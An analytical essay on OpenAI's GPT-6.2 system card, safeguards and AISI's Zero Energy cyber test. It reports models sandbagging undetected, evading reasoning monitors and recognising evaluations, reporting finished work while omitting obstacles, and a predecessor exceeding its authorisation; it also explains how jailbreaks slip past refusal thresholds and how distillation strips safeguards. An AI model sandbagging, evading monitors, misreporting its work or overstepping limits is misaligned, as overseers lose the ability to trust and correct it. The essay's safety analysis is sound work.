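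Researchers can also check how well their tests work by deliberately training a flaw into a model, such as a habit of hiding what it can do, and asking a separate team to find it. AISI has run an exercise of this kind to compare ten ways of detecting sandbagging. These exercises can estimate the chance that a bad model gets clean results, which system cards leave out. If auditors catch nine out of ten deliberately flawed models, that chance is about 10% for flaws of that kind. It could be higher for flaws that emerge by themselves during training, which may be harder to find than planted ones. Even so, a system card would be much more informative if it reported the catch rate beside its clean results.

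Real use provides a different kind of evidence because customers create situations that testers didn't think of and that contain fewer signs of a test. OpenAI monitors Astra's work inside the company and all of its outside work that involves tools. This monitoring is limited because a model's written reasoning doesn't always fully or faithfully describe what it is doing. A developer also can't use evidence from a general release to justify that same release, but it can start with a small group and widen access as evidence comes in. OpenAI did this inside the company, restricting Astra for an initial period before letting more staff use it as a coding agent.

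## GPT-6.2: a card that labels which tests informed the decision

Seven weeks after cancelling the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI released two successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as an efficient model for everyday work. Sol, the cheaper of the two, shares its name with GPT-5.6 Sol, which was a flagship.

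OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) separates the tests behind its threshold determinations from those included for information. It may not be the first OpenAI card with such labels, but they are directly relevant to finding the claims that support a release.

### What the labels cover

OpenAI lists some tests under headings such as "Evaluations used to assess Critical biological capabilities" and others under "Additional informational assessments". Every area of risk has both kinds of heading. The thresholds in the headings and OpenAI's determinations are:

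| Area | Thresholds named in the labels | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.2 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | High and Critical | High | High |
| Cybersecurity | Critical | Critical | Critical |
| AI self-improvement | High | High | Below High |

Astra is the first model OpenAI has released outside the company that meets the High threshold for self-improvement.

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that biology scores fell slightly on the tests for the High threshold and rose slightly overall on those for Critical. He thought the models probably didn't deserve a Critical rating in biology, but he wasn't confident.

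The hacking results changed much more. One internal test used flaws in the Chrome browser and V8, its JavaScript engine, made public between June and August 2026. A model succeeded if it made the target computer run code of the attacker's choosing. Astra did this in 53.5% of attempts and Sol in 50.5%, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). Some of the gain could come from training data, since a model released in November had more chance to learn from public accounts of these flaws than one released in September.

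The security firm Irregular ran a separate evaluation, in which Astra found and exploited unknown flaws in widely used systems. One flaw let a malicious app read private data on a popular mobile operating system without permission. But no model broke into a fully protected target or solved any of the 15 hardest challenges. Infobae reports the Chrome and Irregular results without their labels, so its readers can't tell whether OpenAI used either to reach its rating.

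It is unclear why Astra and Sol are on different sides of the self-improvement threshold. Sol was three points behind Astra on the Chrome test and came within half a point of it on a coding benchmark called FrontierCode 2.0, where Sol cost about a fifth as much. OpenAI also says many of its employees use Sol as their default model for technical work. The two models may differ more in skills that these tests don't measure, such as planning a long research project. To judge that, a reader needs both models' scores on the self-improvement tests and the cutoff score for High.

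### Considered, but with what weight?

Readers can learn from a heading like "used to assess" that OpenAI considered a test, but not how much the test counted or what result would have changed the determination. Under OpenAI's framework, the determination is a holistic judgement, so a strong result on one test can outweigh a weak result on another.

The cybersecurity ratings show why the weights matter. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) rated the company's models below Critical and reported that they couldn't carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. In November, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Critical, although no model had broken into a fully protected target in Irregular's evaluation either.

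These two decisions can be consistent, because a model can meet the Critical threshold in either of two ways. As OpenAI defines it, the model must do one of the following:

- find unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened, critical systems and develop working exploits for them without human help;
- devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

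The unknown flaws that Astra found are evidence for the first route, and the unsolved challenges are evidence mainly against the second. GPT-6 Astra had also been rated Critical since September, so OpenAI would need a good reason to give a lower rating to a successor that did much better on the Chrome test. This explanation is plausible, but readers have to piece it together themselves. OpenAI could have included it in a sentence or two for each determination.

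The labels provide only part of what the STREAM standard calls for. They narrow the list of tests that could have contributed to a determination, but they don't show how much each one contributed or what evidence would have changed OpenAI's mind.

Tests listed under "additional informational assessments" can still matter to the release decision. The framework requires OpenAI to consider all the available evidence, so if one of those tests had shown Astra designing a dangerous new pathogen by itself, the company couldn't have ignored the result. And not every test in the other group supports the release. OpenAI had already accepted that both models were High in biology, so the slight fall in scores on the High-level tests didn't change what the framework required.

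It is also unclear who did the weighing. The day after the date on the card, OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee. That wording leaves open whether the group reviewed these particular determinations.

### Which capability claims the release still needs

Once OpenAI declares that a model has met a capability threshold, the case for release depends on the safeguards rather than on tests of that capability.

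This applies most fully to cybersecurity. A claim that a model is High still implies that it isn't Critical, but OpenAI has no level above Critical. Although the hacking scores are the most alarming figures reported from the card, higher scores could not have moved the models into a stricter category. The scores do affect how good the safeguards need to be, because a jailbreak is more useful to an attacker when the model can exploit a browser flaw in half its attempts.

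In biology, the release still depends on the claim that neither model is Critical. If that were false, the framework would require Critical-level safeguards against biological misuse, both before release and during development. Some of the protections OpenAI put in place for hacking, such as stronger security for the weights, would help here too. Mowshowitz wrote that he would have worried more about biology if the models weren't already Critical in cybersecurity. But securing the weights doesn't stop a customer from asking for help with a pathogen, so OpenAI would have had to show separately that its biology safeguards were good enough.

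The evidence for "not Critical" in biology also has a weakness that doesn't affect the cybersecurity rating. Sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test, can hide a dangerous ability but can't fake one. According to the card for GPT-6 Astra, the model could sandbag without detection when OpenAI pushed it to evade the monitors. GPT-6.2 Astra is better still at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests, and it shows more signs of recognising an evaluation. None of this shows that it held back on the biology tests, and Mowshowitz said his worry was mostly about sandbagging in general. Still, a low score from such a model is weaker evidence that it lacks the ability than the same score from a model that can't sandbag undetected or recognise an evaluation.

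The two self-improvement claims have very different consequences. If Sol were High, OpenAI would need to give it the security controls the framework requires at that level. The company says it applied its strongest safeguards to both models, so Sol's security may already meet that standard. If it does, the release doesn't depend on Sol being below High.

If Astra were really Critical in self-improvement, OpenAI would have to halt development until it had specified safeguards that met the Critical standard. No other capability claim about the two models would affect the company as much if it were false. Yet the labels in this area mention only the High threshold. The same tests might show that Astra is far below Critical, particularly if it only just reached High, but the labels don't mark any test as evidence for that.

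### The safeguards, claim by claim

OpenAI describes the safeguards for GPT-6.2 as "our strongest safeguards yet", but the framework requires them to be sufficient. The case that they are sufficient rests on several narrower claims:

| Claim | Reported evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The models refuse dangerous hacking requests | Stricter default limits, at some cost to legitimate users | Whether an attacker can get round the refusals |
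| The models resist jailbreaks | Worse results than GPT-6 Astra at first, then an adjustment | How much of the lost resistance the adjustment restored |
| Attackers can't extract the models' hidden reasoning | Success in an internal test fell from 54.0% to 0.2% | Copying the models from their visible answers |
| OpenAI can catch misbehaviour by the models | Monitoring that can stop a task | Behaviour that a model conceals |
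| The weights and research systems are secure | Encryption, isolation and attacks by OpenAI's own models | Attacks by skilled people |

The evidence for the first claim includes an admission against OpenAI's interest. According to Infobae, the company acknowledges that the stricter limits hinder some legitimate research into security flaws, and that both models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted cybersecurity work. OpenAI would be unlikely to say this about a new product if the limits had changed nothing. But a model can refuse more requests from honest users and still comply with a determined attacker.

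#### The fall in jailbreak resistance

In early tests, both models resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI responded by adjusting which high-risk requests the models refuse.

For example, suppose a model rates the danger of each request from 1 to 10 and refuses anything it rates 8 or higher. A jailbreak disguises a request that deserves a 9 so that the model rates it 7 and answers. If OpenAI lowers the threshold to 6, the model refuses the disguised request, along with every honest request it rates 6 or 7. But the model is no better at recognizing disguised requests, so a jailbreak that gets the same request rated 5 still works.

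If the real adjustment worked similarly, it would explain why the models became less useful to legitimate security researchers and why Mowshowitz described the regression as only partly mitigated.

The regression may affect only one layer of protection. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra without the classifiers that screen conversations in the product. One test used a fixed set of attacks written by other AI models. Half came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to generate training data, which made it harder for Astra to pass by recognising familiar attacks. In another test, attackers adapted to Astra's answers over several turns, and Astra passed only if it withstood every attempt. If OpenAI tested GPT-6.2 in the same way, the classifiers could still stop an attack that worked on the model. How often they would do so depends on whether attacks that work on the model also work on the classifiers.

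In September, OpenAI had listed GPT-6 Astra's greater resistance to jailbreaks among the most important things to know about the safety of that launch. The next Astra was less resistant, at least at first, and the release went ahead. That is compatible with the framework, which doesn't require each model to beat the previous one, so readers can't treat improvement over the last model as the standard. They need to know the lowest level of resistance OpenAI would accept and whether the adjusted models are above it.

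#### Incomplete reports to users

Another regression resembles one of the ways the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra fell short, which was in how it reported its work to users. GPT-6.2 performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but both models were more likely to report on their work without mentioning obstacles they had met. For example, a coding agent might say it had finished a feature without mentioning that it couldn't run the tests.

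OpenAI said it was investigating the cause but released GPT-6.2 anyway. This suggests that OpenAI doesn't cancel every model that is worse than its predecessor on an important measure of honesty. GPT-6.1 Astra may have been much worse, or its tendency to exceed its authorisation may have mattered more.

#### Copying the model

*Distillation* means training one AI model on the output of another. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* explains that someone could use GPT-6.2's output to train a new model with similar hacking skills but without the refusals or classifiers. The result would be much like stealing the weights, so the claim that the safeguards are sufficient also depends on preventing this kind of distillation.

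A model's hidden reasoning is especially useful for such training because it contains steps that the final answer leaves out. OpenAI had automated attackers try to recover the reasoning a model had produced for an earlier prompt. On average, they succeeded in 54.0% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and in 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones.

This is a large improvement, and the test was harder to pass than a fixed list of known tricks because the attackers could adapt their methods. Still, the result comes from OpenAI's own test of one route. A competitor or criminal can also train a model on GPT-6.2's visible answers, summaries and use of tools. OpenAI's researchers treat that as the baseline and study how much more hacking ability a second model gains from the exact reasoning. A fall to 0.2% limits the extra gain but does not lower the baseline. The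 older figure also shows that GPT-6 Astra went on sale with a weakness in this area that attackers could exploit more than half the time in OpenAI's test.

#### Monitoring and security

Before OpenAI let more of its staff use Astra for coding, it assessed the model's behaviour, strengthened the isolation of its research systems and built Control Room, a central system that monitors models and can stop them. OpenAI now monitors its frontier models in most settings inside and outside the company, including all internal work that involves tools.

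The company says it depends more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of a model's alignment, and that alignment and controls on the wider system become more important as more people get access. The public release therefore relies more on Astra's alignment than training did. This is awkward because Astra is better than its predecessor at recognising tests and evading monitors. Mowshowitz thought that monitors that see a model's actions as well as its reasoning could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape, at least for now.

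For security, OpenAI trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of their sandboxes. This is a sensible test of containment because the attackers improve along with the models they are testing. It is weaker evidence that an outside group could not steal the weights, which OpenAI needs to show because Astra is rated High in self-improvement.

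### GPT-6 Cyber, two weeks earlier

About two weeks before GPT-6.2 came out, OpenAI released a specialised hacking model, GPT-6 Cyber, only to selected partners, company security teams and other trusted defenders. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card for it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* objects that OpenAI called GPT-6 Cyber too risky for general release and then sold models with comparable abilities to the public.

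GPT-6 Cyber is a dangerous model. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that researchers used it to find 81 unknown Firefox flaws, which Mozilla classified as high-severity. It helped them develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. It also completed 95% of the tasks in a test of attacks on business software such as GitLab.

Whether GPT-6.2 is equally capable is harder to say. OpenAI calls the two GPT-6.2 models its most capable released models for cybersecurity tasks, which supports PYMNTS if the comparison includes GPT-6 Cyber. The published results come from different tests, though, so they don't settle the matter. The products differ more clearly in their protections:

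| | GPT-6 Cyber | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity rating | Critical | Critical |
| Who can use it | Selected security organisations | Paying ChatGPT users and developers |
| Main protection against misuse | Choice of users, with the riskiest tools limited to approved internet addresses | Stricter refusals by default, with separate vetting for cybersecurity functions |
| Help with hacking | Extensive, for defenders | Less than GPT-6 Astra gives on permitted tasks |

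OpenAI can therefore reply to PYMNTS that, as with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, different safeguards justify different access to similar abilities. An ordinary customer isn't supposed to get GPT-6 Cyber's abilities from GPT-6.2, even if the underlying model has them. Only someone who can get past GPT-6.2's refusals can use those abilities, so PYMNTS goes too far in suggesting that anyone probing a bank's customer portal now has such a tool.

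But this answer makes refusals the main difference between the public product and the restricted one, and OpenAI found a regression in jailbreak resistance. If the adjusted boundaries fail, restricting GPT-6 Cyber protects much less than it seems to.

The restricted release depends on different claims. Vetting users doesn't prevent the model from overstepping by itself. Business Today reports that GPT-6 Cyber stayed within its limits in 99.93% of cases in a test designed to tempt it, without the safety prompts that OpenAI adds in the product. The older GPT-5.6 Cyber did so in 94.49%. That result supports a release to trusted defenders but provides little evidence for the public release of GPT-6.2, where many users may be trying to misuse the model.

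In July, OpenAI had also argued more generally for wide access, saying that GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, so a broad release would help defenders first. It warned that this opportunity might shrink as models got better at attacking. The argument is harder to make for Astra, which exploited recent browser flaws in more than half its attempts. It also fits poorly with a public model that OpenAI has made less useful for permitted security work. The case for selling GPT-6.2 to everyone makes more sense as a case for its other uses, such as law, finance and science, with its hacking abilities restricted as far as possible.

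### The Zero Energy test

In December 2026, AISI published an outside test of how dangerous those abilities are without the lock. Its researchers had worked with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre for five months to build Zero Energy, a simulated company network. They had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

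The network belonged to a fictional firm doing sensitive commercial research. AISI gave a model the goal but no hints and, unlike in its earlier tests, did not plant a route to the target. To succeed, the model had to obtain the hash of an administrator's password, a scrambled version that an attacker can reuse to log in. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that the network had automated defences but no security team to notice and respond to an intrusion. AISI turned off the models' cybersecurity safeguards and kept the test disconnected from the internet.

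| Model | Successful runs | Median cost of a successful run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. An infrastructure fault ended a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra early.

Twelve successes in 12 runs is strong evidence despite the small sample. GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on this network is very likely above 78%, by the same equation as for a safeguard that never fails in testing. All the runs used the same network, so the 78% doesn't apply to other networks. The runs can't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra is more reliable than GPT-6 Astra, since neither failed, but they show that it was much cheaper to use.

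Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's explanation that a misconfiguration gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after getting inside, so the test didn't show whether they could have broken in from the outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

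Other features could have made the test too easy or too hard. The simulated network was smaller and simpler than a real company's and had no cloud services or real users. But AISI thought the models could probably do more than they had shown, and the National Cyber Security Centre thought the network was probably better protected than many real ones.

Even with the setup error, the results support OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is Critical in cybersecurity. The model devised a new attack on a protected network from a high-level goal, which is most of what the second route to Critical requires. The missing part is the initial break-in. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure in this independent test also gives some support to OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.6 Sol was below Critical. The model's general release in July depended on that claim.

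The release of GPT-6.2, however, depends on the safeguards, which AISI had turned off. AISI confirmed the claim about Astra's abilities, which least needed confirming for the release. If Astra had failed every run, OpenAI might have been too cautious about its abilities, but the release would have been no less justified. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* rightly notes that the result doesn't show that the model can reliably breach any protected organisation.

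UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50* relays OpenAI's reply, obtained by The Guardian, that the public version has stricter limits and that customers need separate approval for its cybersecurity functions. The reply is relevant because it refers to the protections that AISI removed, but it restates the claim about the safeguards without adding evidence.

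The test does make it easier to judge what is at stake if the safeguards fail. In July, OpenAI argued that severe harm takes a chain of successful steps, and that its safeguards put barriers along the whole chain. A model that can complete most of a network attack in one run, for less than $200, leaves the attacker fewer steps to manage. The safeguards then have to interrupt the model during the run, because the attacker may need to make few further requests.

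AISI, which has attacked the safeguards on earlier models, could test this directly by giving skilled attackers the public version of GPT-6.2 and measuring how long they need to get a complete attack out of it.
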